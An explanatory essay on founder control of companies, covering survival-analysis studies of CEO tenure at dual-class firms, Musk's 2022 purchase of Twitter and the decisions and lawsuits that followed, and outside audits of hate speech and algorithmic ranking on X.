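In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) tested whether founders with extra votes can remain chief executive whatever the results, as critics often assume. They studied American companies with venture capital backing that went public between 2002 and 2020. They found 79 whose insiders held high-vote shares, matched each with two single-class companies of similar size, industry and listing date, and followed the chief executives until July 2025.

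In July 2025, 75 of the 237 chief executives still had the job, so their full tenures were not yet known. Leaving them out, or treating that month as their departure date, would bias the result towards short tenures. Survival analysis deals with this by counting the time each of them had served so far without assuming that they then left. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

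Suppose ten chief executives take their companies public and one leaves in the first year, so 90% remain. Five of the other nine listed so recently that their records end after one year. Of the four whose records continue, one leaves in the second year, so 75% of those four remain. The estimated chance of lasting two years is 0.90 × 0.75, or 67.5%. Dropping the five short records would give 60%, and assuming that all five stayed would give 80%. The median tenure is the time it takes for the estimated chance of still being in the job to fall to 50%.

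| Result for chief executives at listing | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in the job after listing | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Left because of a sale or bankruptcy | 16% | 32% |
| Resigned or lost the job otherwise | 38% | 39% |
| Still in the job in July 2025 | 43% | 26% |
| Annual chance of leaving without a sale or bankruptcy | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Estimated share of departures due to poor performance | 66% | 59% |

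Chief executives at dual-class companies stayed more than a year longer at the median because their companies were acquired less often. Aran and colleagues found no significant difference in how often chief executives left for reasons other than an acquisition. The lower acquisition rate fits Bebchuk and colleagues' prediction that controllers with small stakes would turn down generous offers. However, the rate may also be lower because founders who hope to sell their company are less likely to ask for extra votes.

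The last row of the table rests on an indirect estimate. Aran and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by their previous year's share returns compared with their industry's. They assumed that no chief executive in the best-performing fifth left because of poor results, so they used that fifth's departure rate as the normal rate for all other reasons. At dual-class companies, about 4% of chief executives left each year in the best fifth and 19% in the worst. The overall rate was about 11%, and they attributed the excess over the normal rate, 66% of all departures, to poor results.

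The seven-point gap between 66% and 59% is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −46 to +56 points, so the study could easily have missed a large difference in either direction. The order also reverses when performance is measured by returns not adjusted for industry, with estimates of 43% for dual-class companies and just under 60% for single-class ones. The study does establish that extra votes do not generally make a chief executive immune to bad results.

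Adams and Ferreira found a similar result on tenure in a larger sample, which included 466 dual-class companies, but the result depended on which companies they counted. Among chief executives who had already left, those at dual-class companies had served an average of 3.95 years, compared with 4.66 years at single-class companies. When Adams and Ferreira counted only companies that had listed by 2015, the order reversed, with averages of 5.61 years at dual-class companies and 5.21 years at single-class companies. Dual-class companies tend to have listed more recently, so fewer of their long-serving chief executives have had time to leave.

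Chief executives of dual-class companies often kept much of their power after leaving. Aran and colleagues studied 31 who left without a sale, including one who fell ill. When they left, they held 36% of the votes on average, compared with 6% for those at single-class companies. Sixteen became chair of the board, and four later returned as chief executive. In July 2025, 35% were still officers or directors, compared with 11% at single-class companies.

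### Founders with a secure majority

Few of the chief executives in these studies could outvote everyone else. Aran and colleagues studied 79 chief executives of dual-class companies, of whom 11 had more than half the votes after listing. The median chief executive had 18.4%, and venture capital investors together usually had more. Aran and colleagues found no significant link between chief executives' votes and their chance of leaving, but 11 people are too few to rule one out for majority holders. Companies where venture capitalists had more votes replaced their chief executives more often, which suggests that it matters whether anyone else has the power to remove them.

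Averages also give a small company as much weight as a very large one. Adams and Ferreira found only 21 founders, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who were still chief executive at least 11 years after a dual-class listing. They suggest that a few extreme examples may have created the impression that such founders stay permanently. The average may be the right guide for an investor choosing among hundreds of companies, but one founder who controls a platform with billions of users can matter more to the public than all the others combined.

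The older studies also describe a different kind of company. Between 1995 and 2002, the best predictor of whether a company had dual-class shares was being named after a person, followed by being in the media industry. The typical controller was a newspaper or broadcasting family, not the founder of a young software company. Masulis and colleagues' results on cash, pay and acquisitions come from the same period, and nobody has shown that they hold for recent technology companies.

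The problem in more recent samples is different: founders who win extra votes differ from those who do not. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) attributes the growth in founder control to founders' bargaining power. When investors badly want shares in a company, its founder can obtain both a high share price and extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the price. Cremers and colleagues accept that this could explain most of their results. Matching companies by size and industry does not solve the problem, because researchers cannot match them by how promising investors thought they were. In studies of tenure, the bias could also run in the opposite direction, since founders who fear dismissal may bargain hardest for protection.

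### Safety, speech and users

These studies measure what happens to shareholders and chief executives, not whether founder control makes a product less safe, changes which opinions people see, or harms users. The data reflect such effects only if they change profits, pay or the share price, so a decision that harmed users but increased advertising sales would probably count as a success.

The studies also do not record whether anyone inside the company could refuse an order. The closest evidence, on boards, is mixed. Baran and Forst (2015) found that dual-class companies with larger wedges had less independent and less experienced boards between 2000 and 2012. Adams and Ferreira found little difference between the boards of dual-class and single-class companies that listed from 2000 to 2025. But they could measure only whether directors were executives, so a founder's close friend with no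 job at the company would count as an outsider.

The statistical studies don't cover companies with a single private owner, because those companies have no public share price. Evidence about them has to come from individual cases.

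## The purchase of Twitter and its first year under one director

The sale of Twitter lets us compare the same platform under an ordinary board and under one director, which the statistical studies could not do. Before the sale, each Twitter share carried one vote and no shareholder had control. In July 2022 the board had nine directors, eight of whom were not executives of the company. By the end of October, Elon Musk was the company's chief executive and only director. One case cannot show what usually happens under such control, and much besides the board changed at the same time. But former employees later described the decisions to reporters and under oath, so there is some evidence of who objected and what happened next. This evidence probably overrepresents people who left unhappy.

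### From largest shareholder to owner

Musk began buying Twitter stock in January 2022 and within about six weeks owned 9.2%, more than anyone else. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) likens him at this stage to an activist investor, someone who buys a block of shares to press for changes. He posted complaints about Twitter's rules on speech and possible bias in its ranking algorithm. In early April the board offered him a seat, on terms that would have capped his stake at 14.9%. He accepted, changed his mind within days, and on 14 April offered to buy the whole company for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion.

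The board responded with a poison pill, a plan that would let other shareholders buy new stock cheaply if a hostile bidder's stake grew too large. This made a takeover without the board's agreement very expensive for Musk. The directors also refused to negotiate until he showed how he would pay. Once he did, the talks took only days, and the directors unanimously approved the sale on 25 April.

Musk had agreed to skip due diligence, the inspection of a company's records that normally comes before a purchase. Twitter (2022) later told the court that he had given the board 24 hours to accept before he took his offer directly to shareholders, and that the agreement did not mention fake or spam accounts. Twitter's directors had obtained a right to specific performance, which let them ask a court to make Musk complete the purchase.

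Technology shares then fell by about 10% in ten weeks, which made the agreed price of $54.20 a share look expensive. On 13 May Musk posted that the deal was on hold until Twitter showed how many of its accounts were fake, and on 8 July he gave notice that he was ending the deal. Twitter sued in Delaware, calling his strategy "a model of bad faith".

The sale also needed the votes of a majority of all shares. Twitter explained to shareholders before the September vote that the agreement obliged Musk to vote his own 9.5% in favour, even while he was fighting the deal in court. Shareholders approved the sale with 98.6% support. Musk gave in shortly before the trial, and the purchase closed on 27 October at the original price.

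### The lawsuits over the purchase

Investors and regulators sued Musk over his conduct before he owned Twitter. The first dispute concerned the stake he built in early 2022. Under the rules then in force, an investor who acquired more than 5% of a listed company's stock and hoped to influence the company had ten days to disclose the stake. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, alleged that Musk missed the deadline, bought another $500 million of stock from sellers who were unaware of his stake, and saved $150 million as a result.

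Musk's lawyer said the SEC had asked for more than $200 million in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026). The final penalty was $1.5 million, or 1% of the alleged saving. Under the terms in the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026), the trust that held Musk's shares would pay the penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, and the agency would drop its case against Musk himself.

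Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement in July 2026 despite serious misgivings (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*). She thought she could reject a settlement only if it was plainly unreasonable. Musk was the trust's only trustee and beneficiary, and the SEC admitted it had never before settled such a case with a trust alone. The SEC had also dropped its demand that Musk give up the $150 million, which could have compensated the sellers.

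The SEC's lawyers cited the risk of losing and the cost of appeals, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’* (2026). The penalty was also the largest the agency had ever obtained for this violation.

On 20 March 2026, jurors in San Francisco found that Musk had defrauded Twitter shareholders with two May 2022 posts about fake accounts. In July, Judge Charles Breyer upheld the verdict on the 13 May post but found Musk not liable for the 17 May post because the market had not reacted to it, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk’s Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026). Breyer also thought a jury could conclude that Musk had used fake accounts as a pretext to get out of the deal.

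A lawyer for the investors has estimated that Musk could owe $2.6 billion plus interest. Musk appealed in November 2026 (Reuters, *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict*, 2026). He argues that nothing connected the 9.7% fall in the share price on 13 May to anything false in his post, and that many investors probably did not rely on the post when they sold. He also faced a private suit in Manhattan over the late disclosure of his stake in Twitter.

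These cases concern a buyer's duties to the people selling shares. They do not cover how Musk used the company after he bought it. Twitter's users had no similar claim over the sale.

### What the old board bargained for

Twitter's directors got shareholders a very good price. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo calculate that $54.20 a share was about 38% above the share price before news of Musk's interest, a premium worth $10.3 billion to shareholders other than Musk. The directors then held Musk to that price when the market fell.

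The directors and top executives also stood to receive large sums. Bebchuk and colleagues put the total at about $215 million for four executives and $93 million for the eight other directors, including $76.5 million for Omid Kordestani. These totals appear to include the full price of shares the recipients already owned, which overstates their gain from the sale. In July 2022, all the directors and executive officers together could vote about 1.7 million shares, on which the premium came to only about $25 million.

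The agreement did not limit how Musk could change Twitter's content rules, and Bebchuk and colleagues found no sign that the directors sought even an informal pledge about them. The risk was visible because Musk had publicly criticised the company's restrictions on speech and had said he preferred temporary suspensions to permanent bans.

The agreement also did little for employees. It promised those who stayed the same base pay for a year but gave them no right to enforce that promise, and it stopped Twitter from offering extra severance pay before the sale closed. Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people dismissed in the first round would have cost $185 million, or 1.8% of the other shareholders' premium.

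The directors have a partial defence under Delaware law. Under the *Revlon* decision of 1986, directors who have decided to sell a company must seek the best price for its shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that before signing, Twitter's directors could have kept the poison pill and refused to sell without some protection for employees or company policy. No rival bidder was offering a similar price, and the near-unanimous vote suggests that shareholders would have accepted a slightly lower one.

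According to a commentary on JD Supra, which publishes lawyers' articles, Delaware law limits how far directors may consider the interests of anyone but shareholders. The experts quoted by Hinks (2023) in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale ‘overstated’* similarly expect other interests to come second as long as the law puts shareholders first.

Bebchuk and colleagues do not accuse Twitter's directors of breaking the law, and they consider the company's sale typical. Two earlier studies, which together covered more than 220 company sales, found that corporate leaders generally disregarded the interests of employees and others when they negotiated.

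A promise to users would also have been hard to enforce. Once the sale closed, Musk controlled both the buyer and Twitter, so neither would have sued him for breaking it. Someone outside the company would have needed the right to sue. Independent directors are the standard remedy for a controller who mistreats other shareholders, but Twitter's had good reason to sell a public forum to one person, because he offered shareholders the most money.

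### After the directors left

All nine directors left when the sale closed. Musk dismissed the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and several other senior managers, and became chief executive himself. Other investors had pledged about $7.1 billion and banks had lent the company about $13 billion, but none of them had a seat on the board. Lenders also usually have little power over a borrower until it misses a payment or breaks a term of the loan.

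The day after the sale, Musk announced a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" and promised no major content decisions or reinstatements before it met. The council never met, and he later blamed activist groups, saying they had broken an agreement with him by urging advertisers to leave. He had created this check himself and could drop it without anyone's approval.

In December 2022, Elon Musk asked Twitter users whether he should step down as head of the company, and 57.5% of the votes were in favor. He named Linda Yaccarino as chief executive in May 2023. Her appointment gave the company a second senior decision-maker but gave her no protection from dismissal.

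### Five decisions and the objections to them

A week after the purchase, Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's 7,500 employees. Some found out when they could no longer log in to their work accounts. Musk wrote that he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day, and that everyone dismissed had been offered three months' pay. He then gave the remaining staff a day to commit to long hours "at high intensity" or leave.

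Executives suggested checking whether the first layoffs would fall disproportionately on people of colour, but Musk allegedly declined. Within days of those layoffs, managers were asking some of the people they had dismissed to come back. Former employees sued, claiming that 57% of the women had lost their jobs, compared with 47% of the men. By the end of February 2023, about 1,800 employees remained.

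Musk also reversed many of Twitter's bans. Twitter had permanently suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Musk restored his account in November 2022 after a small majority of users supported this in a poll. He then restored nearly all the other banned accounts, including some suspended for violent threats or harassment. That month Twitter also stopped enforcing its policy against misleading information on COVID-19.

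The sale of verification badges caused problems fastest. A blue check mark had previously meant that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a public figure or organisation. On 9 November 2022 the company began selling the mark for about $8 a month without checking buyers' identities. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the company's safety staff had warned in writing about impersonation before the launch. Impostors bought check marks, and one posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended sales within days and relaunched the service in December with more checks.

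Since 2016 the Trust and Safety Council, a group of civil society organisations and experts, had advised Twitter on harassment, child protection and similar problems, but it had never had the power to block a decision. Three members resigned on 8 December 2022, saying that users' safety was declining. Four days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting.

The suspension of journalists that month involved Musk's own interests most directly. The account ElonJet used public flight data to post the location of his private plane. In early November, Musk had cited his tolerance of the account as proof of his commitment to free speech. On 14 December, after what he described as a stalker's attack on a car carrying his son, Twitter suspended ElonJet and introduced a rule against sharing people's live locations.

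The next day Twitter suspended about ten journalists, several of whom had covered the dispute. Musk accused them of endangering his family. Press freedom groups, United Nations officials and a vice-president of the European Commission all objected. Musk held another poll, in which most voters wanted the accounts back immediately. He began restoring them on 17 December, but some of the journalists still had to delete posts before they could use their accounts again.

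### The privacy order

After the sale, Twitter was still bound by a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Musk could replace the directors who had accepted the order, but he could not cancel it. In May 2022 Twitter had agreed to pay $150 million for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided to secure their accounts, which broke an earlier FTC settlement. The new order required the company to assess privacy risks before launching a product and to let an independent assessor examine its privacy programme.

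On 10 November, the day after the verification launch, news broke that the executives in charge of privacy, information security and compliance had resigned. The FTC opened an inquiry and questioned former employees. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a federal court to end or change the FTC's order and to excuse Musk from testifying. X argued that the inquiry was biased and out of control, and that the FTC had improperly pressured the independent assessor.

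The Justice Department answered for the government in September 2023 with extracts from the former employees' testimony. They had testified that the verification service went on sale without the company's usual security and privacy review, and that departures had left nobody responsible for more than a third of the company's privacy controls. The department argued that Musk had personally directed operations in ways that might have put users' data at risk, and that the agency therefore needed to question him.

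The testimony is useful evidence because the witnesses had direct knowledge and spoke under oath. But one side selected it, and it did not establish that X had broken the order. In November 2023 a magistrate judge refused X's requests, which left the order in force.

The problems began before Musk took over. According to a Tulane University timeline, a former employee filed a confidential complaint in July 2022, more than three months before the sale closed, alleging failures in data security and in compliance with the FTC's order. The old board had not prevented those alleged failures. Under Musk, however, a new product could reach users more quickly after specialists had raised concerns. The order let the government demand explanations afterwards, but it gave no one inside the company the power to delay a launch.

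### The case for what Musk did

Before he bought Twitter, Musk wrote in an April 2022 filing with the SEC that free speech is "a societal imperative for a functioning democracy" and that the company would not serve it in its current form. By July 2022 Twitter had removed almost 100,000 posts and suspended more than 11,000 accounts under its COVID-19 policy. Users had not voted for those rules and had been unable to get the old management to change them, so someone who thought the rules silenced legitimate argument could see the purchase as a correction.

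Some of Musk's changes also gave outsiders a larger role. Community Notes lets volunteers attach explanations to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. Twitter started the programme in 2021 as Birdwatch and expanded it worldwide after the purchase. Volunteers have added notes to Musk's own posts. In March 2023 the company published much of the code for its ranking algorithm. The release left out the data and some of the models needed to reproduce what any user saw, but it disclosed more than Twitter's main competitors had.

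Supporters also point out that the service kept running. Many former employees predicted serious failures when the staff shrank by three-quarters. There were several outages in early 2023, but the site did not collapse. This is good evidence that Twitter did not need 7,500 people to keep the site online, but weaker evidence about moderation, privacy or account security, where a failure can go unnoticed for months.

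The suspension of the journalists is the main weakness in the free-speech defence. Musk made an exception to his principle when it affected his family, and nobody at the company could hold him to what he had written five weeks earlier. Parents who fear for a child's safety may well judge the rule involved poorly, so most institutions would have someone else decide.

### Revenue and value

Twitter had revenue of $5.08 billion in 2021, most of it from advertising. Bloomberg, citing internal documents, reported that revenue in the first half of 2023 was $1.48 billion, almost 40% less than a year earlier. Musk wrote in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and that the company was still spending more cash than it took in, partly because of its debt.

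The company's estimated value fell too. In October 2023 it granted employees shares at a price that valued it at about $19 billion, less than half of what Musk had paid a year before. In March 2025 his AI company xAI bought X in a share exchange that valued X at $33 billion after subtracting debt. That is close to what Musk and his fellow investors had put in, since loans covered part of the original price. But Musk controlled both companies, so the figure does not show what an independent buyer would have paid.

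These numbers reflect an industry-wide weakening in advertising in 2022 and the heavy debt added by the purchase, as well as the effects of single-person control. But some of the loss was closely tied to Musk's own conduct. In November 2023 several large companies stopped advertising on X after he endorsed an antisemitic post. He apologised for the post but, in an obscene outburst on stage, told the departing advertisers not to advertise.

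The theory of amenity potential allows for an owner who accepts such losses. Musk said in an April 2022 interview that he was not buying Twitter to increase his wealth. If he meant it, lost revenue restrained him less than it would have restrained directors who answered to ordinary shareholders. His fellow investors shared the losses but had no vote on the board and no public market where they could easily sell.

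### How much sole control explains

Debt, haste and Musk's aims could each have led a company with a full board to make some of the same decisions. A fair way to judge the effect of having one director is to assume the same pressures and ask what another person with real authority might have changed.

| Decision | Other pressures | What a second decision-maker might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Debt payments and falling advertising sales | The speed, and which specialists stayed |
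| Restored accounts | Musk's views on speech | Individual review of the worst cases |
| Paid verification | The need for income from subscriptions, and a launch within two weeks | A delay until identity checks were ready |
| End of the Trust and Safety Council | Musk's distrust of its advice | Very little, since it could only advise |
| Suspension of journalists | Fear for his family | Possibly the whole decision |

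Debt explains much of the first row. Observers expected the purchase loans to cost about $1 billion a year in interest and fees, or $2.7 million a day, about two-thirds of the daily loss Musk gave as his reason for the layoffs. A private equity firm that had borrowed as much would probably have made deep cuts too. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, laid off 11,000 people the same month. However, managers would not have had to ask people back so soon if someone had made Musk wait for a list of essential jobs.

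Musk's aims explain the restored accounts better than his position as sole director does. Meta and YouTube also let Trump return in early 2023, so a company did not need a sole director to reach that decision. The comparison is imperfect because founders also controlled most of the votes at Meta and at YouTube's parent company. Musk used a poll that he had written and was free to ignore. Meta, by contrast, had set a two-year suspension after criticism from its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, and it announced penalties for further violations when it lifted the ban.

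Haste and sole control are hard to separate in Twitter's launch of paid verification. A company in a hurry can still stop a launch if a senior manager has the authority to say that the product is not ready. Twitter's specialists saw the danger and put it in writing, but nobody could act on their warning against Musk's wishes. An independent board might not have provided that check, because directors seldom review a single feature before launch.

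The journalists' suspensions are the best evidence from the first year of single-person governance risk. The debt gave Musk no reason to suspend them, and doing so went against his stated aims. He had a personal stake in the dispute, the company wrote the relevant rule during it, and he chose how and when to back down. But a board of his friends and business partners might have let him do the same.

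## What measurements of X show about content and ranking after the purchase

Researchers outside the company have tried to measure whether Twitter carried more hate speech after Musk bought it, and whether its ranking algorithm favoured his posts and opinions. They have to separate the effects of Musk's decisions from those of users' behaviour, outside events and the ranking system he inherited.

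### How outsiders study a platform

The simplest method is to compare the number of posts of a certain kind before and after an event. This shows what people wrote but doesn't show who saw it.

Researchers can study what people see on X by creating test accounts and recording the posts the platform shows them. They choose whom each account follows, so they know what information they gave the algorithm, but a test account may not behave like a person. Volunteers can also donate copies of their own feeds. These feeds are real, but they reflect years of the volunteer's choices. A randomised experiment assigns people to different feeds by chance, so later differences between the groups probably come from the feed rather than from those earlier choices.

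X offers two feeds, which gives researchers a convenient comparison. The Following feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The For You feed uses the ranking algorithm to choose and order posts, and it adds some from accounts the user does not follow. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define the amplification of a type of post as

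(share of the For You feed ÷ share of the Following feed − 1) × 100%.

If political posts make up 30% of the Following feed and 36% of the For You feed, their amplification is 20%.

Academics could once download large numbers of posts through a free research service. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) lost their access partway through the study they published as *X under Musk's leadership*. Their comparison sample shrank from 25 minutes of ordinary posts a day to five, and they had to leave out December 2022 because the data were incomplete. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access to data.

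Studies of later periods mostly record what a browser displays. This method works for a limited set of accounts or feeds, but researchers cannot use it to count posts across the whole platform or recover the feeds people saw before the purchase.

### Hate speech and fake accounts

Hickey and colleagues studied English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, a period that includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. They chose five random five-minute periods a day and collected posts from them that contained words from a list of slurs and other hateful terms. They then rated the posts with Perspective, a Google program that scores text, and kept those that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity and no more than 0.3 for sexual content. To check this filtering, they read 100 posts from before it and 100 from after it, and judged 44 of the unfiltered posts and 91 of the filtered ones clearly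 harmful.

The estimated average number of hateful posts per week rose about 50% after the purchase, from 2,179 to 3,246, while ordinary posts rose 8%. The increase in hateful posts is 44% if the worst week is left out, when Americans were arguing over a beer advertisement that featured a transgender woman. Posts with racist slurs rose 42% and those with transphobic slurs about 260%, but the whole sample had only about 3,000 posts, so the figures for single categories are less reliable than the total.

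By contrast, Musk announced in November 2022 that hate speech was getting fewer views than before the purchase, but he did not explain how the company identified hate speech, according to an earlier study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023). In December he wrote that views were still declining.

Both sides could be right, because Musk referred to views and Hickey and colleagues counted posts. They had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes instead. Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70% in their detailed results, although they describe the rise as a doubling in their summary. Most of the rise came from an increase in the number of hateful posts, since the average likes per post rose only from 2.4 to 2.7. X had promised to let people post more freely while limiting how far hateful posts spread. If that policy had worked, likes per hateful post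 should have fallen. Likes are an imperfect measure of views, but they are better evidence than a company figure with no published method.

The cause of the increase is less clear. Hate speech began to rise shortly before Musk took over, so his first decisions as owner cannot explain all of it. Hickey and colleagues suggest that some users expected looser rules because he had promised them. The company later restored banned accounts, cut its safety staff and deleted protections for transgender people from its rules, but American elections took place in the same period, so the data are not enough to separate these influences.

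Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that seemed to act together because they used the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same obscure posts or were active at the same times. They found no significant fall in these accounts' posting. These methods make mistakes, and one flagged the National Basketball Association's account. But a separate test for automated behaviour also found no improvement. A random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase looked more like bots, on average, than 100 from before it.

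### Ranking before the sale

Twitter's algorithm already favoured the political right in several countries before Musk bought the company. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022), a team of Twitter staff and academics, compared users on the ranked feed with users whom Twitter had randomly assigned a chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experiment involved about two million people. According to *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*, in The Conversation, ranking amplified posts by Conservative politicians in Canada by 167% and posts by Liberals by 43%. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

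An amplification of 167% means that people with the ranked feed were 2.67 times as likely to see the posts. So the algorithm increased the reach of both sides, but unequally. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that predicts which posts will get a reaction will favour whichever politicians provoke more reactions.

This is the baseline for any claim that Musk tilted X's feed to the right, so finding that the feed leans right is not enough to show that he tilted it.

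### Musk's own posts

Efstratiou and colleagues analysed feeds that another team had collected from 806 American volunteers between 11 and 27 February 2023. That month, Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers increase the reach of his posts (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024). Most of the volunteers leaned left, so Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left.

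Musk's posts appeared in 94 of these 376 people's chronological feeds and in 179 of their ranked feeds. No other account had nearly as large an increase. The US president's official account appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked ones, and *The New York Times* appeared in 33 fewer ranked feeds than chronological ones. Musk's was the account that most of the volunteers followed, but popularity alone does not explain his increase, because several other popular accounts appeared in fewer ranked feeds than chronological ones.

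Ranking also gave more exposure to accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted. It showed them to an average of 1.5 more of the 376 volunteers than similar accounts he had not interacted with. His attention may have caused the difference, or he may have replied to people whose posts were already spreading.

Right-leaning accounts gained reach overall, but the advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for Musk's attention, verification and how often an account stirred up conflict. They conclude that ranking probably rewarded behaviour more than political opinion. But left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments. Musk's attention is also one way an owner can influence a platform, and he had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict. Adjusting for his attention therefore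 removes part of the owner's influence from the comparison.

Graham and Andrejevic looked for a later change in engagement with Musk's account and other prominent political accounts, using data from January to 25 October 2024. They kept a running total of how far each measure of engagement was above or below its average. Such a total changes direction when the usual level of engagement shifts lastingly. The shift came around 13 July, when a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump.

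| Measure | Rise for Musk | Rise for the comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 1.52 times |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 1.24 times |

The shooting could easily explain the rise that all the accounts shared. Retweets and likes grew faster than views, which suggests that people who saw political posts cared more about them. An algorithm change alone would not necessarily have that effect.

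Musk's additional gain is harder to explain. His advantage over the other accounts was largest in views, which ranking affects most directly. This is consistent with a boost to his account, but also with a surge of curious readers who viewed his posts without liking them. His endorsement was major news about him personally, so the comparison accounts are a poor guide to how his views would have grown without a boost. The timing does not help distinguish these explanations either, because he endorsed Trump shortly after the shooting.

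The published averages combine Musk's posts on every subject. A better test would separate his posts about politics from those about rockets or cars, because news interest should mainly raise the figures for political posts, while a boost to the account should raise them for all posts.

Graham and Andrejevic compared five popular accounts from each party. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that the Republican accounts gained more views than the Democratic ones after mid-July, but that there was no significant difference in retweets. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that outsiders cannot know whether X changed its algorithm. Because of limits on data access, they also could not be sure they had collected every post.

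### Political posts during the 2024 election

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and recorded 9.79 million posts from their For You feeds. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody. The accounts never liked, shared or replied to any posts.

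The accounts that followed nobody show what X recommended when it had almost no information about a user's politics. Ye and colleagues measured exposure by giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed, which people are more likely to see. Among the 20 authors shown most to these accounts, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%.

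New users therefore probably saw more from the right than from the left during the campaign. This could have happened without an instruction to favour the right. If right-leaning authors were posting more on X by then, or getting more reactions, an algorithm that ranks by expected reactions would have shown more of their posts. Ye and colleagues had no independent measure of the posts available to recommend.

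The accounts with political interests mostly saw posts from their own side. Musk was among the authors whose posts X reduced most for the left-leaning accounts, compared with the balanced ones. This is evidence against X simply boosting his posts equally for everyone, though it could have boosted them and still personalised each feed.

Morosini and colleagues made their test accounts more lifelike by inventing 14 people from census and polling data and giving each one 80 accounts. They used an AI model, GPT-4o, to play each person and choose, for every post, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The 1,120 accounts browsed both feeds between 5 and 28 November 2024 and recorded more than 200,000 posts.

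The For You feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts compared with the Following feed, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning characters, and reduced the visibility of left-leaning posts for right-leaning characters.

This can be consistent with the finding of Ye and colleagues that left-leaning accounts saw fewer right-leaning posts, because the two teams made different comparisons. A left-leaning user can see more right-leaning posts in the For You feed than in their own Following feed and still see fewer than a balanced user does.

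Both audits cover a few weeks around an unusually heated election. They also predate the 2025 update in which X added its chatbot, Grok, to the ranking system, so neither can show how the current system treats political posts.

### Whether the feed changes opinions

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% were using the For You feed and the rest were using the Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

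Volunteers with a browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

| Share of posts | Following feed | For You feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

The ranked feed leaned modestly towards conservative posts, though liberal posts remained almost twice as common. The drop in news was much larger. The ranked feed also strongly favoured popular posts, averaging 13,212 likes per post, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

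People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero but are wide, with the one for the Trump question running from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The switch did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

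Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because, after switching it off, people keep following accounts they discovered through it. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic one followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch.

Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may react differently from people who never changed the default. The shift in opinion also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. For most participants, the study relied on self-reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

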